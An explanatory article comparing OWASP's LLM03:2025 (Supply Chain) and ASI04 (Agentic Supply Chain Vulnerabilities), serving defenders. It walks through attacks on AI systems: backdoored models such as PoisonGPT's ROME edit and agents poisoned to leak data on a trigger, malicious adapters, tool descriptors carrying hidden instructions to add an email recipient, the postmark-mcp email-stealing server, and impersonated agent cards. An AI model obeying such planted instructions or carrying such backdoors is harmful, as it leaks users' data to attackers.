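# How OWASP's ASI04 (Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities) relates to LLM03:2025 (Supply Chain)

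## The two OWASP lists and what LLM03:2025 covers

LLM03:2025 (Supply Chain) and ASI04 (Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities) are entries in two lists of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Both entries deal with harm that reaches an AI system through something another party made, hosts or updates. LLM03:2025 covers the software packages, models, small add-ons to models, and data that go into an application built on a large language model (LLM), as well as the terms on which suppliers provide them. ASI04 extends this to what an agent loads and trusts while it runs, such as tools and other agents. The two overlap because an agent also contains a model and software packages, so a tampered model falls under both.

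LLM03:2025 belongs to the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which began in 2023 and has had three editions. The cover of the 2025 edition is dated November 18, 2024. OWASP's download page gives August 3, 2026 as the release date of the current edition, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives August 4. OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on December 10, 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, where ASI stands for the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group behind the list.

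An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps. A customer-service agent might read a complaint about a late parcel, look up the order, check the courier's tracking page and issue a refund. The model takes each action by calling a tool, which is a named function with a description of what it does. Tools often come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. The company that runs the agent may have no control over that server.

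"Supply chain" here means everything a system depends on that someone else made, hosts or updates. For conventional software, that is mostly code. An LLM application also depends on model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and nobody can review those line by line as they would source code.

### The contents of the entry

OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* lists nine kinds of risk, ten safeguards and thirteen attack scenarios. The first risk is software packages that are out of date or have known flaws. OWASP had already covered these in its older top ten for web applications, and considers the danger greater when developers use such packages while building or fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further on new data). One of the entry's examples is ShadowRay, an attack on Ray, a framework that many vendors use to manage AI infrastructure. OWASP believes attackers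 exploited five vulnerabilities in Ray and reached many servers.

Several of the risks concern the model itself. A model can be old and no longer maintained. It can also contain hidden biases or backdoors (behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it), which can come from poisoned training data or from direct changes to the weights. OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" and says that inspecting the file offers little assurance. Testing may not reveal the problem either. In one scenario, an attacker strips the safety features from a popular open model, trains it to do well on insurance questions and published safety benchmarks, and leaves in a few narrow triggers, so a buyer who relies on the benchmark scores would have no reason to look further.

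Weak provenance makes this worse. Provenance is the record of where a component came from and who has handled it since. Model developers usually publish a model card describing the model, but the card does not prove who made the file. SC Media's guide to the OWASP list notes that many models and adapters circulate with no cryptographic proof of origin. An attacker can therefore take over a supplier's account on a model repository, or open one with a similar name. In OWASP's scenario, the open model WizardLM is removed, people search for copies, and an attacker publishes a fake under the same name with malware inside.

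The list has a separate entry for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. It also covers shared services that developers use to combine models (merging) or change their file format (conversion). Merged models have topped a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and OWASP points out that merging can be used to bypass review. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack on a conversion service on Hugging Face that was meant to move models into a safer file format.

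Models that run on a phone or other device add the device's manufacturer, operating system and firmware to the supply chain. They also give attackers a copy of the model to take apart. In OWASP's scenario, an attacker extracts the model from an app, replaces it with a tampered one, and persuades people to download the repackaged app directly. OWASP cites a real attack of this type on predictive AI, which classifies or estimates rather than generating text. It affected 116 apps on Google Play, including apps for recognising banknotes, parental control and face authentication.

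Two of the nine risks need no attacker. Software and datasets come under many different licences, some of which restrict commercial use or redistribution, and a company that loses track of them has a legal problem. Suppliers can also change their terms and privacy policies. In the last of the thirteen scenarios, a model operator starts training on its customers' data unless they opt out, and a model memorises sensitive material. A security team looking only for malicious code would miss both risks, but they are supply chain risks because a supplier's decision changes what happens to the application's data.

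LLM03:2025 does not list poisoned datasets separately among its nine risks, because the 2025 list has a neighbouring entry, LLM04:2025 (Data and Model Poisoning). OWASP acknowledges that the two entries share some risks, and one LLM03 scenario describes an attacker who corrupts public data so that models fine-tuned on it quietly favour certain companies. Other scenarios cover rented hardware, with attacks on cloud servers' firmware and on data left in the memory of graphics processors.

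### How a bad component gets in

A developer lists the packages an application needs. An installer looks up each name in a registry, usually PyPI for Python, and fetches the package and all its dependencies. An attacker who can publish under one of those names, or take over an existing package, can get code onto the developer's machine or the production server. The code runs with whatever access the application has, and the attack does not involve the language model.

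The compromise of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, followed this route in December 2022. PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions its developers release daily, depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project hosted on its own index. The name was free on PyPI, the public registry, so an attacker uploaded a malicious package under it without having to break into PyTorch. Because the installer gave PyPI precedence, people who installed a nightly build between December 25 and December 30 could receive the attacker's version, which collected files such as login keys and sent them out.

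More recently, in March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that gives applications a single interface to models from many providers. LiteLLM handles the access keys for every provider an application uses, so controlling it is more valuable to an attacker than controlling a typical library. Agents and plain chatbots both use the package, so the case fits ASI04 and LLM03:2025 equally well.

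An attacker can download an open model, alter it, and publish the result where developers will find it. A developer then fetches it by name, sees normal behaviour in tests, and builds on it. In PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration of this attack, researchers at Mithril Security altered the open model GPT-J to give false historical information on specific prompts. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. SC Media reports that the altered model passed benchmarks and answered other prompts normally.

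The researchers used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats a weight matrix W in one layer of the model as a lookup table. The table maps a vector k, which stands for a subject, to a vector v, which stands for a fact about that subject, so that v = Wk. ROME adds to W a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors, chosen so that k yields a different fact while other inputs yield nearly what they did before. The edited model, PoisonGPT, output that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. A general benchmark has thousands of questions, so an edit to one fact barely changes the score.

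PoisonGPT was a demonstration by researchers, and it shows that the route was open, though not how often criminals take it.

A LoRA adapter has much the same mathematical form as that edit. It leaves the original weight matrix W alone and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Adapters, including malicious ones, therefore take little compute to train and are easy to share.

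The adapter can reach an application in two ways. A developer can merge it into the base model, which produces a new file that no longer matches the original and that few people will have examined. Or a serving platform such as vLLM can download the adapter and apply it to a model already in use. This leaves the base model's file unchanged, so a check of its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file's exact contents) still succeeds even though the model behaves differently. The adapter therefore needs its own check. OWASP describes both ways and adds a scenario in which the attacker infiltrates the supplier while the adapter is being made, so that even a buyer who knows and trusts the supplier receives the altered version.

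LLM03:2025 covers the supply chain both before and after an application goes live, since adapters, package updates and new terms of service can all arrive later. In these cases a person or a configuration file normally determines what the system loads, whereas an agent that looks for a tool in the middle of a task may choose one by itself.

### The 2026 revision

The number of the supply chain entry has changed with every edition, and "LLM03" has now meant three different things.

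| Edition | Supply chain entry | LLM03 means | LLM04 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | LLM05 | Training Data Poisoning | Model Denial of Service |
| 2025 | LLM03 | Supply Chain | Data and Model Poisoning |
| 2026 | LLM04 | Excessive Agency | Supply Chain |

Excessive Agency is the risk that an LLM system takes damaging actions because it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. A policy or audit report that cites "LLM03" without a year could mean either Excessive Agency or supply chain risk. In November 2026, the menu on OWASP's page for *Securing Agentic Applications V2* still linked only to the 2025 and 2023/24 lists, so someone who looked up LLM03 through that menu would find Supply Chain rather than Excessive Agency.

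Supply Chain fell from third place to fourth in 2026 under a new ranking method. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the document, reports that OWASP also collected 7,714 LLM incidents for the 2026 edition, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter.

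OWASP points out that the incident data is biased. Ranked on incidents alone, prompt injection (input that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend) would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP kept it first, arguing that well-defended companies stop most attacks before they become public records. The count includes only recorded incidents, so it is not a reliable measure of danger.

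Supply Chain's fall of one place is weak evidence that attacks through suppliers became rarer or less harmful. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, which moved both Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning down by one.

The subject matter of the entry seems to have changed little. An article SC Media produced with OWASP lists third-party models, training data, adapters and model artifacts, which attackers may poison, tamper with or replace. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a walk-through on a Taiwanese technology site, lists pre-trained models, adapters, packages and datasets. Eric also distinguishes supply chain risk and poisoning from the six of the ten risks that arise on the path of a single request, where permission limits and output checks can catch them. A bad component enters when someone acquires, builds or updates the system, and then affects every request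 that follows.

The 2026 LLM list adds a statement of its scope. It covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers the model as an actor, with tools it can call, memory it keeps between sessions, and effects on other systems. The security company Mend.io, in its own *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, decides which list governs an AI component by asking whether it can call tools, whether it carries information from one session to the next, and what it can write to. That division is too simple for supply chain risk, because a chatbot that is given tools still has its packages, model and adapters. Invicti reports that the 2026 document treats the lists as complementary, with neither covering everything alone.

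The division is also less clean within the LLM list than it sounds. Eric reports that the 2026 document lists a malicious or compromised tool that the system called earlier among the things that can trigger Excessive Agency. LLM03:2026 therefore already includes bad tools from outside suppliers, but it treats them as a cause of harmful actions and doesn't address where they came from, as a supply chain entry would.

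OWASP connects the lists through a single appendix, which replaces the links previously in each entry and maps all ten LLM risks to nine other frameworks, including the agentic list. Each mapping refers to a fixed version of the other framework, so later renumbering will not change its meaning. The entries for Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources) also cross-reference the agentic list.

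## What ASI04 adds: components an agent loads while it runs

The published ASI04 covers agents, tools and related material that come from third parties and may be "malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit". OWASP names models and their weights, datasets, tools, plug-ins, other agents, the interfaces that connect them, registries and update channels. A registry is a directory where a developer or an agent finds and fetches components. The interfaces are MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents from different makers use to pass each other work. Cox (2026) quotes OWASP's wording in *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten* and finds it hard to call ASI04 a single threat, since practically every agent contains something from a third party.

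The list covers both components that a developer installs in advance and those an agent loads as it works. OWASP emphasizes the second group. In the published passages that Cox quotes, OWASP says LLM03:2025 focuses on "static dependencies", whereas agents assemble their capabilities at runtime, during the task.

OWASP's earlier public draft, *ASI04*, compares the two entries at greater length. It describes LLM03:2025 as mainly about "static corruption of training data, model weights, or tokenizer artifacts" (a tokenizer splits text into the pieces a model processes). ASI04 is about the layer that assembles prompts, context and tool calls while the agent runs, so the concern moves from what a supplier ships to how agents load, share and trust it. This wording makes LLM03:2025 sound narrower than it is, since LLM03:2025 also covers software packages and suppliers' terms.

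### From search to call

The security company Snyk's training lesson *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* describes an invented fintech firm whose finance agent reconciles invoices and sends payment reminders. The agent can find and install new tools, such as one for sending email, through an internal registry that passes requests on to public packages and community MCP servers.

The agent first queries the registry, gets back names and short descriptions, and picks one. In Snyk's story a developer makes the choice, but the weakness is the same because people and models both rely on the name, the summary and the position in the results. An attacker who can publish to the registry can write an entry to fit the query, and publishing is often easy. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* reports a trial in which nine of eleven public MCP registries accepted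 a malicious test server without review. An attacker who breaks into the registry itself can alter a genuine tool's entry, so that even a careful search returns the wrong component.

Next the agent resolves the name to a package to download or the web address of a server. At this step, an attacker can register a name one letter away from the real one (typosquatting), or copy a genuine tool's identity and interface so that the fake behaves as expected. An attacker can also take over the address behind a genuine name, without creating a look-alike.

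The agent then loads the tool descriptor, which consists of the tool's name, a description and the format of its inputs. For an email tool, the inputs might be a recipient, a subject and a body. Whoever runs the server writes the description and can add to it. In Snyk's story, the descriptor contains a passage disguised as mandatory configuration guidance, which requires an extra recipient on every outgoing email "for compliance archiving". The attacker can also start with an honest description and change it later, so the person who approved the tool may never see the text that the model reads.

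The agent's software has to put the descriptor into the model's input, along with the developer's instructions and the user's request, because the model needs a description of what a tool does to choose it. But the model receives all of this as text, and a malicious instruction about how to fill in the recipient field looks much like a legitimate one. The model may well ignore a suspicious instruction. If it complies, the attack succeeds without any flaw in the code, and a scanner that looks for malicious code won't detect it. OWASP calls this tool-descriptor injection.

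Finally the agent calls the tool, using permissions that the company gave it for its real work. A server on the same machine can usually reach whatever the user's account can reach, while a remote server gets the data and credentials that the agent sends. In both cases the attacker controls the reply and the code that handles the request, and can make that code do more than the agent requested. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's two leads, describes a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub whose output suggests follow-up actions. The agent treats the suggestions as part of the workflow and carries them out with its own credentials. When OWASP launched the list, it cited an attack involving GitHub's MCP server as its example of ASI04.

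A bad tool can also spread from one agent to others. In Snyk's story, the registry stores the email connector as approved, and the firm's collections and procurement agents start using it too. Each agent has access to different data, so the security team has to work out which agents used the connector, what they sent, and whether anyone acted on the stolen information.

### Prompt templates and other agents

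Besides tool descriptions, some agents load prompt templates from a remote source each time they start. A prompt template is reusable instruction text that a developer or program inserts into a model's input. Velida's *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* describes Biotrackr, a personal health data agent that reads its main instructions from a cloud configuration service. If someone edited the text there, the agent would behave differently after its next restart, and the code's change history would not show the edit. An attacker who can write to such a store can change the agent's standing instructions, which gives them more control over the agent than hiding a sentence in one tool's description would.

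A shared prompt can also contain more than text. LangSmith, a platform from the company LangChain for building and testing LLM applications, has a public hub where users share prompts and agents. Rapid7 describes a 2026 flaw in the software developers use to download prompts from the hub. The downloaded file could include model settings and other objects that affect how the program runs. Older versions of the software treated a stranger's public prompt the same way as one from the developer's own organisation.

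AgentSmith, a flaw that the security company Noma Security disclosed in June 2025, affected the same hub. An attacker could upload an agent already set up to use a malicious proxy, a server that relays traffic between the agent and the company providing its model (The Hacker News, 2025). Anyone who adopted the agent would then send their prompts and their API key (the secret code that identifies a paying customer) through the attacker's machine. The attacker could also alter the model's answers on the way back. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and LangChain has since fixed it. *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025) presents it as a researchers' finding, not as a theft. The harm came from a single network setting and did not depend on the model obeying a hidden instruction.

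Agents can also hand work to other agents. Under A2A, an agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes its identity and abilities. An agent with a task to delegate picks a partner based on the descriptions in the available cards. A malicious agent could claim to be the best fit for every job, or impersonate a trusted company's agent, and it would then receive the task and any data needed for it.

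A genuine agent can also end up with a false card. A developer writes the card, an automated build system packages it, and a registry or configuration store holds it until other agents read it. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* points out a gap in systems that check an agent's identity only when it starts work. These systems don't tie the card that other agents read to the build that produced it, so someone who breaks into the store can edit the card unnoticed.

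### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025 a malicious MCP server turned up in real use. Postmark, a service that companies use to send automated email, kept the code for its own MCP server on GitHub. It had not published that server on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, someone else copied the genuine code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp.

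Koi Security, which discovered the attack, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at giftshop.club, a domain belonging to the package's developer. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17, 2025, and lists password reset links, invoices, internal messages and customer data among the exposed material. Reset links are especially dangerous because someone who opens one before it expires may be able to take over the account.

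ThaiCERT counts more than 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Some of those may have been automated or of a harmless earlier version, so the count doesn't show how many people were affected. Nor can it be used to confirm or rule out Koi Security's claim of "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails". OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, identified the package as malicious on September 26, nine days after the bad version came out. Removing the package from npm left it on the computers where it was already installed, so The Stack urged people who had installed it to delete it and replace any credentials that might have leaked.

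The attack worked at two points in the sequence from search to call. The name led people to the wrong package, and if an agent then asked the server to send an invoice to one customer, the code would also send it to the attacker. The attack didn't depend on the descriptor, and there were no hidden instructions for a model to detect. Snyk's invented version also ends in blind copies of emails, but there an instruction in the descriptor adds the extra recipient. A reviewer could have found the real attack by comparing the code in versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16, but the same comparison would miss a change in text that a remote server supplies.

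ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* quotes Koi Security's co-founder Idan Dardikman, who argues that MCP servers have the same access as the AI assistants that use them, yet are missing from companies' inventories and supplier checks. Agents make this worse because they may send hundreds of messages a day with nobody watching, whereas a person sending email by hand might look at the recipients now and then.

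### How well the static and runtime contrast holds

Postmark-mcp, one of the scenarios in OWASP's draft, is an ordinary malicious npm package. It imitated a known name, gained users' trust and became malicious in an update, as packages did before there were agents. LLM03:2025 already covers it as a compromised package. ASI04 adds an account of the consequences, because the package had an agent's access to email and received its instructions from a model.

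The contrast is also weak because ASI04 includes models, weights and datasets, which a developer usually obtains before an agent starts work. Researchers at ServiceNow planted a backdoor in agents before they ran by poisoning 2% of the recorded examples used to train them. When triggered, the backdoor leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time. The altered agents did better than before on normal tasks, so a developer comparing candidates might have preferred them. LLM03:2025 also already covers one component that arrives at runtime, the adapter that a serving platform applies to a deployed model.

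Some agents load very little while they run. Velida's health agent has twelve tools, all fixed in its code, and only its main instructions come from outside when it starts. ASI04 still applies to it, but its supply chain looks much more like a conventional application's than like the one in Snyk's story.

Agent skills are harder to classify. A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions that an agent follows for a certain kind of task, sometimes with scripts. Adversa AI, a security company, points out that users install a hostile skill as they would a package, but it acts through its text, like a prompt injection. Checks built for code and checks built for incoming messages can therefore both miss it. OWASP published a separate top ten for skills in August 2026. NVIDIA found a similar mixture in an attack on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A malicious software package, clearly a static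 dependency, took effect through the model by planting instructions in AGENTS.md, a file the agent reads for guidance on a project. NVIDIA concedes that the attacker could already run code at that point.

OWASP's published entry allows for such cases, since it covers both static and dynamic components and describes static dependencies only as the *focus* of LLM03:2025. The *ASI04* draft also covers developers' tools such as editor extensions and AI coding assistants, which people install before any agent runs.

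When a component arrives is therefore a poor way to tell the entries apart. Loading outside components at runtime isn't new either. Web pages have fetched scripts from other companies' servers for decades, although Cox calls the live supply chain virtually unprecedented. Two other features of agents are more distinctive. The model reads parts of the component as guidance, so changing the wording can have effects that once required changing the code. The agent may also select the component on its own, so a person may never decide to trust it. LLM03:2025 covers postmark-mcp well because postmark-mcp needed neither feature, but it offers little help with a poisoned descriptor that an agent finds during a task, which involves both.

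### What ASI04 leaves out

The *ASI04* draft does not mention two of the risks in LLM03:2025, unclear licences and changes in suppliers' privacy terms. These risks also seem to fall outside the published definition, which concerns components that are malicious, compromised or tampered with. A component does not meet that definition just because its supplier openly changes its terms and starts training on customers' data.

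This omission matters for agents. A company can at least read a model provider's terms before signing a contract, but an agent that picks a translation service halfway through a task may send it a confidential document under terms that nobody at the company has read. Even if the service is what it claims to be, the document may end up in a training set. A team that uses ASI04 as its only checklist would need to add the check on a supplier's terms from LLM03:2025.

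The table compares how the two entries treat each type of component.

| Component | LLM03:2025 | ASI04 |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages | Yes | Yes |
| Models and weights | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA adapters | Yes, as a separate risk | As a kind of model weight |
| Datasets | Yes, shared with LLM04:2025 | Yes |
| Prompt templates | No | Yes |
| MCP servers and other tools | Only as software packages | Yes |
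| Tool descriptors | No | Yes |
| Other agents and their cards | No | Yes |
| Registries | For packages and models | Also for tools and agents |
| Licences and privacy terms | Yes | Not in the draft or the published definition |

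## Which LLM03 safeguards still work for ASI04, and which do not

The safeguards in LLM03:2025 still apply to what a developer installs before an agent starts, such as packages and the model. They work less well for a tool that a third party hosts, because most of them examine a file, and the company using the tool never receives one. ASI04 extends the file checks to prompts and tool definitions, and adds limits on what a component can do if it turns out to be bad.

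Velida quotes nine safeguards from the published ASI04 entry. The list differs slightly from the one in the *ASI04* draft. It omits the draft's advice that teams test their own systems by attacking them with poisoned components, and it adds a kill switch that can disable a tool, prompt or agent connection everywhere at once. The draft classed signing, allowlists, pinning and sandboxing as "classical" measures that an organisation should have in place before it adds anything specific to agents.

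| Safeguard | LLM03:2025 | ASI04 | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier vetting | Yes, including terms | Through curated registries | The supplier looked acceptable when someone checked |
| Allowlist | Trusted suppliers and verifiable sources | Yes | Someone approved the component |
| Inventory | Yes | Yes, with periodic re-checks | What someone declared |
| Hash | Models | Also prompts, tools and settings | The contents have not changed |
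| Signature | Models and code | Also prompts, tool definitions and messages between agents | Who signed the contents |
| Patching | Yes | Not mentioned | The version includes the known fixes |
| Testing | Models, before adoption | Components, when they change | How the component behaved in the tests |
| Mutual authentication | No | Yes | Each agent holds the expected key |
| Repeated checks at runtime | Only for models on devices | Yes | The component still matches its record |
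| Sandboxing | No | Yes | Nothing about the component, but it limits the damage |
| Emergency revocation | Only for apps on unrecognised firmware | Yes | Nothing about the component, but it stops further use |

### What the checks prove

Vetting a supplier takes longer than an agent has in the middle of a task. With an allowlist, people vet suppliers beforehand, and the agent chooses only from those that passed. An allowlist also protects against package names that a model invents. Koi's *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* describes 126 malicious packages that attackers registered under names AI assistants make up when people ask for recommendations. An agent restricted to an allowlist could not install them. But the list is only as reliable as the vetting, which may be a year old.

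An inventory is most useful after something has gone wrong. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's packages, so a team can look up which systems contain a malicious version. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds parts such as models, prompt templates and tool registrations. Neither will list tools the agent found after the team made the inventory, as VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* also points out. A log can fill this gap. *Package Security Defenses for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording every package an agent installs and every registry it queries, along with the task involved, so that a team can later work out which agent installed what, and why.

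Pinning stores the hash of an approved version and rejects everything else, so a supplier's update fails the check until someone approves it. A signature check instead accepts any update signed with the supplier's key, even if the supplier has turned malicious or lost control of the key. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) therefore has the user decide whether to trust the signer before checking the signature.

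Pinning also conflicts with patching, because an exact pin blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. *Package Security Defenses for AI Agents* suggests that agents wait 24 to 72 hours before installing a new version, since most malicious packages are caught within days. That would probably have been too short a wait for postmark-mcp, which a public vulnerability database listed only after nine days. Velida pins packages to exact versions, and a weekly scan proposes updates, which go through automated tests. Its base container image is identified only by the version number 10.0, which the publisher can attach to a new build. Pinning the image by hash, as ASI04 recommends, would keep Velida on the same build.

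When a component changes, ASI04 recommends running the old and new versions on the same inputs and rolling back if the behaviour changes unexpectedly. This comparison can miss a backdoor, just as a model benchmark can.

Mutual authentication makes two agents prove their identities to each other before they exchange work. Usually each presents a certificate and shows that it holds the matching private key. This stops an impostor, but an agent that an attacker has taken over can still pass the check with its own certificate. The check also gives little protection if anyone can register an agent and get a certificate, which is why ASI04 rules out open registration.

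Implementing all nine safeguards takes a lot of work, even for a simple agent. Velida counts only five as fully in place for its health agent. The agent has no SBOM or AIBOM, and nothing checks the hashes of its prompt and tools while it runs. Velida can cut off the agent's access to health data within minutes by revoking a key, but several data services share that key, so revoking it to stop one would stop them all.

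### A local package and a remote server

A company that wants its finance agent to email invoices can install an MCP package on its own machine or connect to an MCP server that a supplier hosts.

For the local package, a developer reviews one version and records its hash and the hashes of all its dependencies in a lockfile. The installer then refuses anything that doesn't match. The agent must not be able to regenerate the lockfile on its own, or it could replace the reviewed versions with whatever the registry currently offers. With that restriction, the installed code stays the same until someone approves a change. The lockfile does not cover anything the code downloads while it runs, and if the reviewed version was already malicious, the company will keep running it.

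When a tool runs on a supplier's remote server, the agent's software can download the tool descriptor and store its hash. If the supplier later adds a sentence to the descriptor asking for an extra recipient on every email, the hash changes and the software can block the tool. But the hash doesn't cover the program that handles requests, which runs on the supplier's machine. The supplier can replace that program with one that also sends every invoice to a third party. If the descriptor is unchanged, its hash still matches and any signature on it is still valid. Testing the server beforehand doesn't solve this, because the supplier can make the switch a month later or for one customer only.

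Re-approval solves part of the problem. NHIMG's *Agentic supply chain security is now part of identity governance* notes that a single approval fails when a tool can change afterwards. If the software asks for approval whenever the description's hash, H(D), changes, a person sees the new description before the model does. A scheduled review can also catch a new owner or new terms of service. Neither check will reveal a switch in what the tool does, from f to g.

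Limited permissions help even when nobody notices the switch. The company can give the local package a credential that can send email from one address but can't read the inbox, and route the messages through a gateway that delivers only to existing customers. The remote server receives every invoice the agent submits, so the company also has to limit the data in each request to it.

Outbound network limits work much better for the local package than for the remote server. A sandbox can let the package connect only to the mail service, which would block uploads to an attacker's server. This would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because a blind copy leaves through the mail service like any other email, but the gateway's rule on recipients would have. With the remote server, the company can control which servers its agent contacts, but not where the supplier sends the data next.

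A company with sensitive invoices therefore has good reason to choose the local package or run its own copy of the server, but it then has to install security fixes itself. A hosted supplier installs them for its customers, but CSC Isle of Man's *Artificial Intelligence Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* warns that those customers depend on the supplier doing it well.

### Malicious packages with valid attestations

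Pinning a package is useful only if the pinned version is safe. A developer can check the version's build attestation, a signed record of the source repository and build system that produced it. ASI04 recommends rejecting packages whose origin nobody can verify, but in May 2026 attackers published malicious packages that would have passed such a check.

The attackers targeted TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), which links to TanStack's own account, reports 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all published within about six minutes on May 11. The attackers did not need to alter TanStack's release workflow, the automated process that builds and publishes its packages.

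SLSA, a project that sets graded standards for build security, describes the attack on TanStack in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). The attackers proposed a code change to TanStack from their own copy of the repository. A badly configured workflow ran their code with the trusted repository's privileges, and the code planted malicious files in a cache that the release workflow later loaded files from. InfoQ's *TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026) cites developers who commented that many organisations don't know GitHub shares caches between workflows. Once inside the release process, the malicious code read a short-lived identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

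The resulting attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch because the packages had come from TanStack's real release process. A check for the expected builder would therefore have passed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the security company StepSecurity as saying that these attestations met SLSA's Level 3, but according to SLSA, npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2. Level 2 ties a package to its source and build system but does not require the platform to isolate builds from one another. Level 3 requires that isolation, which would have blocked the poisoned cache. At either level, as StepSecurity points out, an attestation identifies the process that built a package, and that process may have been compromised. npm also warns in its documentation that provenance does not guarantee a package is free of malicious code.

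Even Level 3 does not protect against malicious source code. The developer of postmark-mcp could have built the bad version from their own repository and obtained a valid attestation. Requiring an attestation from Postmark's repository, rather than accepting any valid one, would have blocked that version.

Other checks could have exposed the TanStack attack. Both workflow runs that published the packages failed, so SLSA suggests an alert for any package that appears during a failed run. Reproducible builds, which ASI04 also recommends, let an outsider build the same source and compare the results. A clean build would not have matched the poisoned one.

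Scanners that rely on lists of known threats are always somewhat late. GitLab dates its advisory May 12, so a scanner that used it could not have warned anyone who installed the packages on May 11. A weekly scan might have taken several more days. Scanners that examine a package's behaviour can be faster. Koi, which sells one, says it caught the malicious code as soon as version 1.0.16 introduced it. Neither type can examine the code on a remote server.

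Containment can limit the damage even when nobody spots the attack. The TanStack malware looked for cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. *Package Security Defenses for AI Agents* recommends installing packages in an isolated environment that holds no credentials and loses network access once the downloads finish. The malware would have found little to steal there. GitHub has also begun testing a tool that logs outbound traffic from build runs, which can reveal a theft but does not prevent it.

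### The cost in autonomy

Companies use agents partly because agents can work out how to complete a task on their own. An agent that can use only approved tools and needs a person's approval before each important step may do little more than a conventional script. That approval may also provide little protection. Sotiropoulos describes a finance worker who approves a fraudulent payment because the agent reports that it has checked the supplier.

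*Package Security Defenses for AI Agents* replies that agents tolerate friction better than people do. That is true of the agent, but the person who needs its result still has to wait out the package's 72 hours.

The limits on an agent can depend on what is at stake. An agent that needs a public exchange rate could try an unknown tool in a sandbox with no credentials or private data. To send an invoice, it could choose freely among approved tools. To change a supplier's bank account details, it would need approval from a person, who should see the old and new account numbers instead of the agent's summary. People would then get fewer approval requests and have more reason to read them.

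An allowlist also removes less autonomy than the objection suggests. It restricts which suppliers an agent can use, but the agent still decides what to do and in what order. Velida's agent can combine its twelve tools in many ways without looking for another. An agent that must work with unfamiliar systems loses more, because nobody can approve in advance every tool it might need.

Rules that sort actions by their stakes have to account for the data an action uses and where its result goes, which makes them hard to write. Translating a document is risky if it is a confidential contract, and a wrong exchange rate from an unknown tool can end up in a large payment. Software outside the model has to enforce the rules, because a poisoned tool description could otherwise lead the agent to treat a risky action as routine.

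## Where ASI04 ends and goal hijack, tool misuse and other entries begin

An agent that sends customer records to a stranger may be running a malicious email tool or misusing a genuine one. The *ASI04* draft places the malicious tool under ASI04, which covers a tool, a memory or another agent that an attacker poisoned, impersonated or hijacked "before the agent even uses it". Misuse of a genuine tool that someone explicitly granted to the agent falls under ASI02 (Tool Misuse and Exploitation).

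The passage misnumbers the supply chain entry it belongs to, as ASI07 in one version of the draft and ASI17 in another. In the published list, ASI07 is Insecure Inter-Agent Communication and there is no ASI17, so anyone who copies the rule should change the number to ASI04.

The draft of the tool misuse entry, M and Goodman's *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, contains the same rule, but its drafters had trouble applying it. Their examples of tool misuse included tool squatting, in which an attacker registers a malicious tool where agents will find it, and a scenario in which a malicious helper agent exaggerates its abilities so that another agent forwards sensitive tickets to it. A reviewer pointed out that this scenario belonged under ASI04, and the drafters agreed to remove it. The published ASI02 seems to keep the division. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a vendor's guide, says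 the entry covers an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool unsafely, for example by deleting valuable data.

The phrase "before the agent even uses it" has to be read loosely. Postmark-mcp became malicious only in an update, so an agent could already have been using it. The distinction depends on the tool's state when the agent makes the harmful call.

### Borders with four other entries

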